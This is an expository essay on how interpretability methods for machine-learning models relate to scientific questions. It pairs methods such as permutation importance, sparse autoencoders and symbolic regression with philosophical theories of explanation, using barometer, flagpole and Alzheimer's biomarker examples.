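# What explanations must be good for in science: matching interpretability methods to scientific questions

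## Models, phenomena and interpretability methods

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to describe how a trained model works or what it has learned. Scientists are interested in it because many of the models that predict best in their fields are too complicated to understand by inspection. For example, they have used interpretability methods to find out which measurements help to predict crop yield, personality traits and seasonal rainfall (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022, *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*). In each case, the scientists want to learn about a phenomenon, meaning some part of the world, such as the crop, the person or the weather. The model is a separate object that a computer built from data about the phenomenon, and a statement can be true of the model but false of the phenomenon.

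### Supervised learning and its notation

Most of this work uses supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. Each example has features $X = (X_1, \ldots, X_p)$, the input measurements, and a target $Y$, the quantity to predict. In medicine, $X$ might be a patient's levels of several biomarkers and $Y$ the presence or absence of a disease. Capital letters stand for the quantities in general and lowercase letters for their values in one case, so $x_j$ is one patient's value of feature $j$. Training produces a function $f$ that turns any $x$ into a prediction $f(x)$.

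A loss function $L(Y, f(X))$ assigns a penalty to each prediction. For numerical targets, the usual choice is the squared error, $(Y - f(X))^2$. The training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside $f$, its parameters, to make the average loss on the training examples small. The modeller wants a small expected loss, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f(X))]$, which is the average over the whole population from which the examples came. A small training loss alone is little evidence of this, since a function that only stored the examples would have zero loss on them. Modellers therefore usually estimate the expected loss on examples that were not used in training.

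Freiesleben and colleagues work through a small case with real data on students in Portuguese schools. An imaginary researcher, Laura, wants to know how language skills relate to skill in mathematics. She begins with a straight line, $f(x) = 10.46 + 0.77x$, where $x$ is a student's grade in Portuguese, measured from the average, and $f(x)$ is the predicted grade in mathematics on a scale from 0 to 20. Both numbers mean something. A student with an average grade in Portuguese should get about 10.46 in mathematics, and each further point in Portuguese goes with another 0.77. Laura then trains a neural network with three layers on all the available features:

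$$f(x) = \sigma_3(W_3\,\sigma_2(W_2\,\sigma_1(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2) + b_3)$$

Each $W$ is a table of weights, each $b$ is a list of offsets, and each $\sigma$ is a fixed function that lets the network fit curves. The average squared error on unseen students falls from 16.0 to 8.9, though some of that gain presumably comes from the extra features, which the straight line did not have. But Laura can no longer say what any of the weights or offsets stands for. Raising a single weight in $W_1$ might raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the other weights.

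### Why nobody can read a network as they read Newton's law

Newton's law of gravitation, $F = G m_1 m_2 / r^2$, is also a function that turns measurements into a prediction. Its symbols stand for two masses, the distance between them and the strength of gravity, $G$, which is the only free parameter physicists have to fit to data. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler point out that a physicist can learn a lot from the form of the law alone, before looking at any data. For instance, it allows closed orbits and becomes unreliable as $r$ approaches zero. Deep networks, by contrast, have millions or even billions of parameters. Their code is often open to inspection, and a physicist could in principle write out every multiplication, but that would do little to help them understand the network.

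Researchers disagree about what kind of difference this is. Gambhir and colleagues hold that a network differs from a classical physical model only in size. Freiesleben and colleagues argue instead that scientists normally build a model so that every variable, relation and parameter represents something in the phenomenon, but nothing in a network's training enforces this. One unit in a well-studied image network responds to the heads of cats, the bodies of cars, and bees. If that is typical, only the network as a whole represents the phenomenon, and the way to learn from it is to query the whole function $f$ rather than study its parts. Some of the methods described next query the whole function, while others still look for interpretable parts.

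### The families of method

A post-hoc method analyses a model after training. The alternative is to restrict the model before training so that people can read it directly. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) gives linear regression 5 out of 5 for readability, decision trees 4 and neural networks 1. Most post-hoc methods exist because models like neural networks are hard to read.

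Feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. The simplest version uses the gradient $\partial f / \partial x_j$, which measures how fast the prediction changes with small changes in $x_j$. For images, researchers usually display the result as a heatmap over the pixels. LIME fits a small linear model to $f$ near one input and uses its weights as the attributions. Shapley values divide the prediction among the features using a rule from game theory.

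An effect curve shows how the average prediction changes across the range of one feature. Laura's curve for the Portuguese grade rises clearly only between about 8 and 17, and few students in her data have grades outside that range. Several versions of effect curves exist, differing in what they assume about the other features as the chosen one varies.

Methods that permute or remove a feature measure how much worse the predictions become without it. Permutation importance shuffles the values of feature $j$ among the examples, which breaks its link with the target, and records the rise in expected loss:

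$$\mathbb{E}[L(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j}))] - \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f(X))]$$

Here $\tilde{X}_j$ is the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ stands for all the others. The leave-one-covariate-out method drops the feature, trains a new model and compares the two losses. Both methods rank the features, but the rankings can differ. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) applied both to one dataset of daily bicycle rentals, using the same kind of model. Temperature, season and humidity were among the top six features each time, but in a different order.

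Attention maps come from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into pieces called tokens. At each layer, it computes weights that determine how much each token's representation draws on the others. An attention map displays these weights as a grid. Gambhir and colleagues caution that it remains unclear how faithfully readings of the grid as a record of the model's reasoning reflect its computation.

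A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on the internal activity of the first. It rewrites a list of activations $a$ as a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild $a$ from $z$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The sparse autoencoder's loss combines a reconstruction error with a penalty for nonzero entries of $z$ (*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). In one common form this is $\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, where a larger $\lambda$ forces more entries to zero. Researchers hope each entry will then track a single concept that a person can name. The field also uses "features" for these entries, although they are patterns inside the model rather than measurements fed into it. The method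 became popular for language models, with papers such as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and has since spread to models of proteins, genes, medical scans and the weather. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder with 22,528 features for a single layer of Walrus, a model that predicts the motion of fluids and other continuous media.

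Symbolic regression searches through many formulas for one that fits a set of numbers well. A scientist can run it on the data or on a model's predictions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets almost perfectly and trained it further to predict gravitational force. They then ran symbolic regression on its force predictions for five samples of simulated solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. The same search did find Newton's law in the predictions of a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the wrong formulas came from the transformer's predictions, not from the search.

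Finally, some models are readable by construction, such as linear regression, small decision trees and formulas with few parameters. The modeller restricts $f$ from the start to functions that a person can follow, but these functions may be unable to describe the phenomenon.

### Model audit and scientific inference

The output of any of these methods can serve two very different purposes, as a recent medical case shows. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the interpretability company Goodfire studied a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. The classifier is built on Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that Prima Mente trained on human DNA sequences and on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and used gradients to rank the resulting features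 by their influence on the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated closely with the length of the DNA fragments. This was surprising because earlier research had connected the disease with methylation.

One could read the ranking as a claim about the classifier, that its diagnoses depend mainly on fragment length. Researchers could test this without recruiting patients by altering the fragment-length signal inside the model, leaving everything else as it was, and seeing whether the diagnoses change. One could also read the ranking as a claim about the disease, that Alzheimer's changes the way DNA breaks up before it reaches the blood. This could be false even if the claim about the classifier is true. If a laboratory had handled the patients' blood differently from the healthy volunteers', fragment length might separate the two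 groups well and have nothing to do with the brain. Goodfire acknowledges this gap and says that only experiments could establish a biological mechanism.

The company did gather some evidence for the second claim. It built a simple classifier from fragment lengths alone and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. The classifier scored 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. That makes it less likely that the signal was an oddity of the first group of patients. However, with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95, and the test could not have revealed a source of error common to both studies.

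Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish model audit, which analyzes a model for its own sake, from scientific inference, which analyzes a model to learn about the phenomenon. An auditor knows something the model may have got wrong, such as the correct answers or a legal rule it has to obey, and therefore distrusts the model and checks it. A scientist hopes the model has picked up something nobody knows yet, and has to trust it enough to learn from it. That trust should come from earlier audits, so the same person may do both jobs, one after the other.

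The difference also affects which inputs are worth trying. An auditor may want to know what a model does with a combination of features that never occurs in nature, since a bug might show up there. The answer is of little use to a scientist, because it doesn't describe anything in the phenomenon. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named this choice in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still uses their terms to sort attribution methods. Statisticians sometimes make finer distinctions. The software paper *xplainfi* (2026) separates a feature's importance for one fixed model, its importance for a learning algorithm across different samples of data, and its importance in the process that generated the data. For example, fragment length could matter a great deal to the existing Alzheimer's classifier and much less to the next one, trained in the same way on other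 patients.

### The question first, or the best explanation first

If one ranking can support such different claims, perhaps no interpretability method is adequate in general. On this view, the scientific question determines what an explanation must contain, what it must be true of and how to test it. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) take this view in *Null importance*, where they decline to look for a universally correct definition of feature importance. They write that someone who only wants good predictions can call a feature irrelevant if the predictions are as good without it, while someone who studies causes will require that changing the feature has no effect on the outcome. They treat these as separate questions, not as rival estimates of one quantity. Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) made a similar point about single decisions in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights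 and Discoveries*: asking why a model made a decision calls for a different explanation from asking why it decided differently about a nearby case.

The rival view is that some explanations are better than others, whatever the question. *Behavior Learning (BL)* (2026) proposes a type of model that is readable by construction and calls that kind of readability the ideal form of interpretability. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies one fixed set of standards (falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability) to sparse autoencoders, attention, probes and models that reason through named concepts, and concludes that none of the four currently meets all three. Users of Shapley values have long had the same dispute. Chen and colleagues report that earlier papers argued that one of two ways of computing these values was preferable in general, but they themselves think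 the choice depends on the application.

A scientist could also take a middle position, requiring every explanation to meet a common minimum and judging it beyond that by the question it is meant to answer. In the bicycle rental example, the analyst's next step depends on which view she takes. If some explanations are better whatever the question, the two rankings are competing attempts at one answer, and she should find out which method to trust. But both rankings may be correct if the right explanation depends on the question, and then she has to find out which one answers hers.

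## Theories of scientific explanation and the request each one answers

To choose between her two rankings, the bicycle analyst has to know what would answer her question. Philosophers of science have worked on a general version of this problem since the 1940s, asking what a set of true statements must contain to explain something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that a bird guide entry can be accurate in every detail without explaining anything about the bird. Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and the statements that explain it the explanans. They have proposed several accounts of how the two are related, and each works well for some scientific questions and badly for others.

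Two simple cases have caused much of the trouble for theories of scientific explanation: a flagpole that casts a shadow, and a barometer that falls before a storm. The barometer is much like a useful feature in a predictive model, so this example uses invented figures to illustrate it. Suppose someone recorded, on each of 1,000 days, whether the air pressure fell sharply, whether the reading on a rather unreliable barometer fell, and whether a storm followed.

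| | Reading falls | Reading steady |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure falls | 190 days, 152 storms (80%) | 10 days, 8 storms (80%) |
| Pressure steady | 40 days, 2 storms (5%) | 760 days, 38 storms (5%) |
| All days | 230 days, 154 storms (67%) | 770 days, 46 storms (6%) |

This barometer helps predict storms, which followed 67% of its falling readings and 6% of its steady ones. Theories of scientific explanation differ over whether the reading also explains the storm.

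### Deriving the event from laws

The modern debate began with Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. For them, an explanation is a deductive argument with at least one law of nature among its premises, which is why philosophers call the account deductive-nomological ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). It has the form

$$\frac{C_1, \ldots, C_k \qquad L_1, \ldots, L_r}{E}$$

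where the $C$s describe particular conditions, the $L$s are general laws, and $E$ describes the event. The argument has to meet four requirements. $E$ must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need at least one of the laws, observation or experiment must be able to test the premises, and the premises must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered asking only for well-confirmed premises. They decided against it because an explanation could then be correct in one decade and stop being correct in the next, when new evidence came in.

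Hempel and Oppenheim's first example suits their account well. When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury dips for a moment before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury inside. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. Anyone who knew the set-up and the laws of thermal expansion could have predicted the dip. In their view, an explanation is not fully adequate unless the same premises, known in time, would have allowed a prediction.

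The flagpole is a difficult case because the same law supports predictions in both directions. If a pole has height $h$ and the sun stands at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, the shadow has length $s = h / \tan\theta$. At 45 degrees the tangent is 1, so a 10 m pole implies a 10 m shadow. That derivation meets all four requirements and seems to explain the shadow. But the same law also gives $h = s \tan\theta$, so a 10 m shadow implies a 10 m pole. The premises are just as true, yet hardly anyone would accept that the pole is 10 m high because of its shadow.

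The barometer raises a similar problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* states it as an argument of the required form: the barometer is falling rapidly; whenever it falls rapidly, a storm is approaching; so a storm is approaching. The barometer in the table is too unreliable for a strict law, but Hempel later added a statistical version of the account, in which the premises must make the event highly probable. A perfect barometer would raise the 67% to 80%, but it would still not be the reason for the storm.

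Accounts of Hempel's answer differ. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replied that direction and relevance are pragmatic matters, which affect how useful an explanation is to someone but not whether it is an explanation. Friedman (1974) reports in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that Hempel accepted the barometer as a counterexample, and that by then he would have claimed only that every explanation of an event must have this form, not that everything with this form is an explanation.

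Even the weaker claim is open to doubt. The philosopher Michael Scriven described someone whose knee hits a desk and tips over an inkwell. "My knee hit the desk" seems to explain the spill completely without citing any law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel answered that anyone who says the knock "caused" the spill tacitly claims that a law connects such knocks with such spills. This saves the account, but it means most everyday explanations depend on laws that nobody can write down.

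### Finding what changes the probability

Wesley Salmon, a leading developer of alternatives to the deductive account, attacked it with a counterexample. John Jones takes birth control pills, and no man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so John Jones does not become pregnant. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but the pills are irrelevant to why Jones does not become pregnant. Salmon concluded that irrelevant premises are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations", and that explanations are therefore not arguments.

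In his statistical-relevance account of 1971, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in detail, a factor $C$ is relevant to an outcome $B$ within a population $A$ if

$$P(B \mid A, C) \neq P(B \mid A).$$

Birth control pills are relevant to pregnancy only among women, because among men the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without them. A full explanation gives the probability of the outcome in the whole population, divides the population into groups with different probabilities, and says which group the case belongs to. The division must be homogeneous, meaning that no further factor would split any group into parts with different probabilities.

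Salmon's example was recovery from a streptococcus infection. If penicillin works only on non-resistant strains, and nothing else affects recovery, patients fall into two groups: those with a non-resistant strain who were treated, and everyone else. The account doesn't require a high probability. Even if only 20% of the first group recovered quickly, membership of that group would still help explain a quick recovery. It would equally help explain a slow one, which Salmon accepted although he knew many people would find it odd.

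Applied to the barometer, the account gives the right verdict as long as someone has measured the pressure. Storms occur on 20% of all days and on 67% of days with a falling reading, so at first the reading looks relevant. But dividing the days by the reading alone does not give homogeneous groups, because the pressure splits them further. Dividing by the pressure does:

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{pressure falls, reading falls}) = \tfrac{152}{190} = 0.80$$

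$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{pressure falls, reading steady}) = \tfrac{8}{10} = 0.80$$

On days of steady pressure, storms followed 5% of the time whether or not the reading fell. Once the pressure is known, the reading adds no information about whether a storm will follow, so philosophers say that the pressure screens off the reading from the storm. The reading does not screen off the pressure from the storm, because among the 230 days with a falling reading, storms followed 80% of the time if the pressure had fallen and 5% of the time if it hadn't.

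The probabilities cannot show the direction of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a common cause with two effects implies the same pattern of relevance as a chain in which one thing causes a second, which causes a third. The table fits the ordinary story, in which air pressure affects both the needle and the weather, and it fits equally well a story in which the needle lowers the air pressure and the pressure then brings the storm. Nobody believes the second story, but the reason for rejecting it must come from outside the table.

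### Changing one thing and watching another

The two stories make different predictions about what happens if someone moves the needle. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin every morning and sets the needle by hand to "falling" or "steady" accordingly. If pressure is the common cause, it will still fall on 20% of days whatever the coin decides, and the probability of a storm will be

$$0.2 \times 0.80 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.20$$

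at either setting. Had the needle been driving the pressure, storms would follow 67% of the "falling" settings and 6% of the "steady" ones.

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, builds a whole account on this kind of test, and uses the barometer to introduce it. An explanation, for Woodward, must answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The differences have to come about through interventions. An intervention on $X$, made to find out whether $X$ affects $Y$, is a process that

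- changes $X$, and is entirely responsible for the change;
- affects $Y$ only through $X$, if it affects $Y$ at all;
- has no correlation with the other causes of $Y$.

The coin toss qualifies. A fall in pressure also moves the needle, but it doesn't qualify because it affects the storm by another route. A natural process with the right causal history would qualify too, so no human has to be involved.

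Woodward's best example is the electric field around a long straight wire. If the wire has charge density $\lambda$, the field at distance $r$ has strength $E = \lambda / (2\pi\varepsilon_0 r)$, where $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. Deriving this formula from Coulomb's law satisfies the deductive account, but Woodward thinks the derivation is explanatory because it also shows what would happen under other conditions. Doubling the charge density would double the field, doubling the distance would halve it, and swapping copper for iron would make no difference. Woodward's account also gives the right answer for the flagpole. Cutting the pole down to 5 m, with the sun still at 45 degrees, shortens the shadow to 5 m. If the sun instead sinks to 30 degrees, the shadow of the original pole grows to 17.3 m, but the pole is still 10 m high.

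This account requires relationships that stay the same under some range of interventions, which Woodward calls invariant, but not universal laws. For example, a regression equation might predict a plant's height from the water and fertilizer it has received. The equation may only describe a pattern in the data, but it explains the height if its coefficients continue to hold when a gardener changes the amount of water or fertilizer within some limits. It need not hold under extreme conditions, such as heating the plant to 1,000°C. By contrast, "all the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, but it is not invariant, because putting a penny in the pocket does not turn it into a dime.

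Woodward concedes that the definition of an intervention already uses the word "cause", and he does not claim to reduce causation to anything simpler. The test is still informative, because one can apply it without knowing whether $X$ causes $Y$. The experimenter with the barometer does have to know other causal facts, for instance that tossing a coin has no effect on the weather. The account's limited scope is a more serious problem. Some philosophers think that certain explanations in biology cite a mathematical feature, such as the shape of a network, rather than a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) observes that interventionists can accept such explanations, but that the standard version of their account does not try to cover them.

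### Following the connection

Interventions can establish that one thing affects another without showing how. A randomized trial, for example, may show that a drug helps patients recover without revealing what it does in the body. Salmon had turned to such questions in 1984, after he gave up trying to define causes by probabilities alone. His new account explains an event by tracing the physical processes and interactions that led to it. A process is causal if it can carry a mark, as a moving baseball carries a scuff. A moving shadow is not a causal process, because a change made to its shape at one point will not persist unless someone keeps making it. Two processes interact when they meet and both are altered from then on, as when two cars collide.

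Tracing the barometer's connections reveals two separate processes. Lower pressure lets a sealed metal capsule inside the instrument swell, and levers turn the needle. Meanwhile, air flows towards the region of low pressure and rises, and its moisture condenses into cloud and rain. The needle is part of only the first process, but it stirs a little air as it turns, so physical processes do run from the needle into the atmosphere. They don't matter to the storm, but their irrelevance is hard to express in Salmon's account.

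Christopher Hitchcock illustrated this objection with billiard balls. A cue leaves chalk on a ball, and the moving ball carries both the chalk and its momentum into a collision. Both are marks on a genuine causal process, but only the momentum explains where the balls go next. The pills raise the same problem, since they enter Mr Jones's bloodstream through genuine causal processes. Salmon first replaced marks with conserved quantities such as momentum and charge, but this did not help, because a ball carries several of these at once. In 1997 he conceded the point and proposed that an explanation needs both a connecting process and statistical relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this combination, since rival causal claims can agree about all the probabilities and Salmon's processes may not be enough to separate them.

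Biologists usually want something more specific than a process that carries momentum. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting set-up to a finishing condition. On their account, explaining a phenomenon means describing the mechanism that produces it, with no gaps, so that a reader can understand how each stage leads to the next. Their main example is the way a nerve cell depolarizes. At rest, the inside of the cell is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. A spreading change in voltage repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped part of a protein in the membrane. The corkscrew turns and opens a pore, and a hairpin-shaped part of the same protein moves into the pore and lets only sodium ions through. As the sodium flows in, the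 voltage inside rises to a peak of about +50 millivolts.

The description stops at molecules and ions. Machamer and colleagues call this bottoming out, and they hold that researchers in each field decide where to stop. Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanism needs above that level. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse gave a role to the opening and closing of membrane channels without specifying the molecules involved. Craver regards it as a sketch of a mechanism and not yet a satisfactory explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his critics reply that leaving out detail often does an explanation no harm and sometimes improves it. Who is right may well depend on the explanation's purpose. A pharmacologist designing a drug to block the channel needs to know its structure, but someone who wants to know how fast an impulse travels may not.

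### Explaining more with less

Detail can get in the way of an explanation, as it does for the pressure of a gas in a container. One mole contains about $6 \times 10^{23}$ molecules, and nobody could trace all their collisions. Even a complete record would omit the important fact that countless other sets of paths would have led to the same final pressure.

Friedman argues that the kinetic theory of gases explains so much because it reduces the number of facts that scientists have to accept without explanation. Before the theory, they had to accept separately Graham's law of diffusion, the specific heats of gases, and the Boyle–Charles law relating pressure, volume and temperature. Afterwards they had to accept only that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, which also govern planets and falling bodies. Friedman objects to the deductive account because he thinks that having reason to expect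 a storm is different from understanding it, and that understanding comes from simplifying our whole picture of nature.

Laws are hard to count because anyone can join the Boyle–Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws with the word "and" and claim to have reduced four laws to one. Friedman therefore counts claims that scientists could accept independently, each on grounds that would not be enough to support the others. By that measure, the combined statement still contains at least four claims.

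Philip Kitcher found technical faults in Friedman's definition and proposed another. In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, he counts patterns of argument. The best set of explanations derives as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible, and the patterns have to be strict enough that their instances really are alike. Kitcher uses this to argue that a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain its height. Scientists already explain the sizes of towers, organisms and mountain ranges by describing how each came into being and what has happened to it since. Adding a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would yield no new conclusions, and relying on the shadow pattern alone would lose many, because unlit objects have no shadows. Kitcher also rejects a pattern based on the shadows that objects would cast if someone lit them properly. To light the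 lining of an embryo's gut, for example, someone would first have to unroll it, and he concludes that such a "pattern" is only a list of unrelated cases. Presumably barometer readings fail to explain storms for a similar reason. Storms can be derived from readings only where somebody has put a barometer, while the pressure accounts for storms everywhere and for the readings as well.

Kitcher goes further and holds that judgements about causes come from this search for unity. Eric Barnes objected in 1992 with an example from the solar system. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, or their present positions from their future ones. Both patterns of derivation use the same laws and the same kinds of premise, and they apply to the same phenomena, so they unify equally well. Yet people take the present to explain the future and not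 the reverse. Kitcher cannot easily reply that fundamental physics does not distinguish the two directions, because he set out to account for the ordinary judgement.

### A network that sees only the reading

Suppose someone trains a network on the 1,000 days with the barometer reading as its only feature. If training goes well, the network will predict a storm with probability 0.67 when the reading falls and 0.06 when it is steady, with an average prediction of 0.20. Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and this average among the features. On a day with a falling reading, the difference is 0.47, and the reading receives all of it because it is the only feature. The reading also matters by permutation importance, since shuffling it among the days raises the average squared error from 0.094 to 0.226.

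Both results are correct as claims about prediction. The network depends on the reading, and the reading carries information about storms. If a scientist took the 0.47 as the reading's effect on the weather, she would be wrong by the full 0.47, because setting the needle by hand does not change the weather. More accurate attribution would not help her, because the attribution is already correct.

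Adding air pressure as a second feature would help. Because pressure screens off the reading, an ideal predictor would then ignore the reading, and the reading's importance would drop to zero. A real network might still use the reading somewhat, because the two features agree on 95% of the days. But the scientist can add pressure only if someone has measured it.

### Five requests

Each of these accounts works best for a different request, which fits Bas van Fraassen's view that the context of a question determines which relation its answer must have to the facts. Each request also has a counterpart among the outputs of interpretability methods. Most of the accounts began as rival definitions of explanation, however, and some of their defenders still see them that way. Woodward, for example, holds that answering what-if questions is both necessary and sufficient for explanation.

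| Request | Account that suits it | Output that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation: could we have seen this coming? | Deduction from laws | A readable model, or a trace of every step, from which the prediction follows |
| Relevance: which factors change the probability? | Statistical relevance | Permutation importance, leave-one-covariate-out |
| Control: what would happen if we changed this? | Interventions | The new prediction after a change to an input or an internal signal |
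| Workings: how does it come about? | Causal processes, mechanisms | Sparse-autoencoder features and the connections between them |
| Economy: how much follows from how little? | Unification | A short formula from symbolic regression |

Interpretability methods resemble these kinds of explanation in form, but they usually explain the model rather than nature. Switching the network's input from "steady" to "falling" raises the predicted probability by 0.61, but it intervenes only on the network and doesn't change the weather, just as turning a barometer's needle doesn't. A sparse autoencoder may reveal parts that work together inside a model without any of them matching a part of the atmosphere. A short formula can summarize a model's predictions without unifying anything in nature, as with the formulas that Vafa and colleagues got from their orbit-predicting transformer.

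Explaining a network's output is easiest to confuse with explaining the event it predicts when the explanation is meant to show that something was to be expected, because the output follows from the network's inputs and weights with a certainty that few events in nature can match. Anyone with the barometer network's weights can derive its output of 0.67 step by step, and the derivation completely explains why the network produced that number. It does not show that a storm will come, since it was just as valid on the 76 of 230 days when the reading fell and no storm came.

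## How a question and a purpose set the standard for an explanation

Whether that derivation is a good explanation depends on whether someone asked about the network or the storm. Van Fraassen (1980) says in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to begin with what people want to know when they ask why. He thought that explanation relates a theory, a fact and the context in which someone asks about the fact, and that earlier accounts had failed because they looked for a relation between only the theory and the fact.

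### One question, four correct answers

Van Fraassen gives a why-question three parts:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

The topic $P_k$ is the fact that the asker takes for granted and wants to understand. The contrast class $X$ contains the topic and the alternatives the asker has in mind. The relevance relation $R$ is the kind of connection an answer must have to the topic and its alternatives. An answer has the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$". It is correct only if $P_k$ and $A$ are true, the other members of $X$ are false, and $A$ has the relation $R$ to the topic and its contrast class.

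Van Fraassen uses the example "Why is this conductor warped?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the asker may be comparing this conductor with a straight one, or its present shape with its earlier one. The asker may also want to know what caused the warping or, if the shape serves a purpose in a power station, what that purpose is.

Suppose a power station has two copper conductors, A and B, each 2 m long. A has a fixed support at both ends and B at only one. Both were straight on Monday. On Tuesday the operators raised the station to full load, and the conductors warmed by 60°C. Copper expands by about 17 millionths of its length per degree, so each conductor gained about 2 mm. B became longer. A had no room to lengthen, so it bowed sideways by about 4 cm. The engineers had planned for this and chose a conductor thin enough to bend, because a stiffer one would have pushed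 against its ceramic supports and cracked them.

| Why is A warped? | Asking for a cause | Asking for a function |
|---|---|---|
| A rather than B | A has a support at each end, so it cannot lengthen | The bend protects A's supports, while B can lengthen freely |
| On Tuesday rather than Monday | Full load heated the bar | The hot bar is 2 mm too long for the gap, while the cold bar fitted |

All four answers are correct, and none can replace another. A had the same supports on Monday, so the supports don't explain why its shape changed. The load heated B as well, so it doesn't explain why only A bent. An engineer who cites the load when asked why A bent rather than B gives a true answer to a different question.

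Van Fraassen also has rules for comparing answers. A good answer favours the topic, which means it raises the topic's probability relative to the alternatives, and no rival answer should screen it off. A falling barometer favours a storm, for example, but once we know the air pressure has fallen, the barometer reading doesn't make a storm any more likely. The fall in pressure screens off the reading, so it is the better answer.

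Sometimes the right response to a why-question is to reject it. Lloyd and Anderson (1993) explain in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* that, for van Fraassen, a why-question arises only if accepted knowledge implies that its topic (the claim to be explained) is true and the alternatives are false, and leaves open that some answer is true. "Why does Alzheimer's disease change the length of DNA fragments in the blood?" fails this test until someone rules out a difference in how laboratories handled the samples. Understanding Goodfire's classifier, however well, cannot answer the question, because nobody has yet established that the disease changes fragment length.

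The outputs of interpretability methods also have contrast classes, which users often leave unstated. In the network that saw only the barometer, the falling reading accounted for 0.47 of the storm prediction when compared with the average prediction, and 0.61 when compared with the prediction for a steady reading. Both numbers are correct, so a scientist who reports either one should state the comparison.

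### Whether anything can explain anything

Van Fraassen thought context could reverse the direction of explanation as well as pick out a question, and he told a story to illustrate this. A guest at a French country house complains that the shadow of a tower is about to reach the terrace. His host explains the shadow by the height of the tower, which he built 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year. Later a maid tells the guest that the host had murdered a servant he loved. He built the tower where he killed her, and made it high enough for its shadow to cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he first declared his love. In the maid's version, the length of the shadow seems to explain the height of the tower.

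Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon disputed this in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987). They replied that the height is explained by the host's desire for a shadow of that length, which he had before he had the tower. One could also say that the maid describes the tower's function. Either way, the shadow doesn't cause the height. The tower would be just as tall if clouds had hidden the sun every evening since it went up. This reply seems right, but it leaves van Fraassen the more modest point that people who ask "Why is the tower so high?" can be asking for different things.

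Kitcher and Salmon's main objection is that the formal definition puts no limit on the relevance relation $R$, so anyone can make one up. Given any two true statements, $A$ and $P$, someone can choose a contrast class containing $P$ and some false alternatives, then define $R$ as a relation that only $A$ bears to $P$ and that class. $A$ is then the only possible answer to "Why $P$?" Their example is the question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year. If $R$ is astral influence, a true description of the positions of the stars and planets counts as an answer.

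Lloyd and Anderson reply that this overlooks a limit van Fraassen had stated: "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors are candidates, and the asker's interests then select among them. Since accepted science includes no astral influence, van Fraassen can reject the question about Kennedy, as Kitcher and Salmon do.

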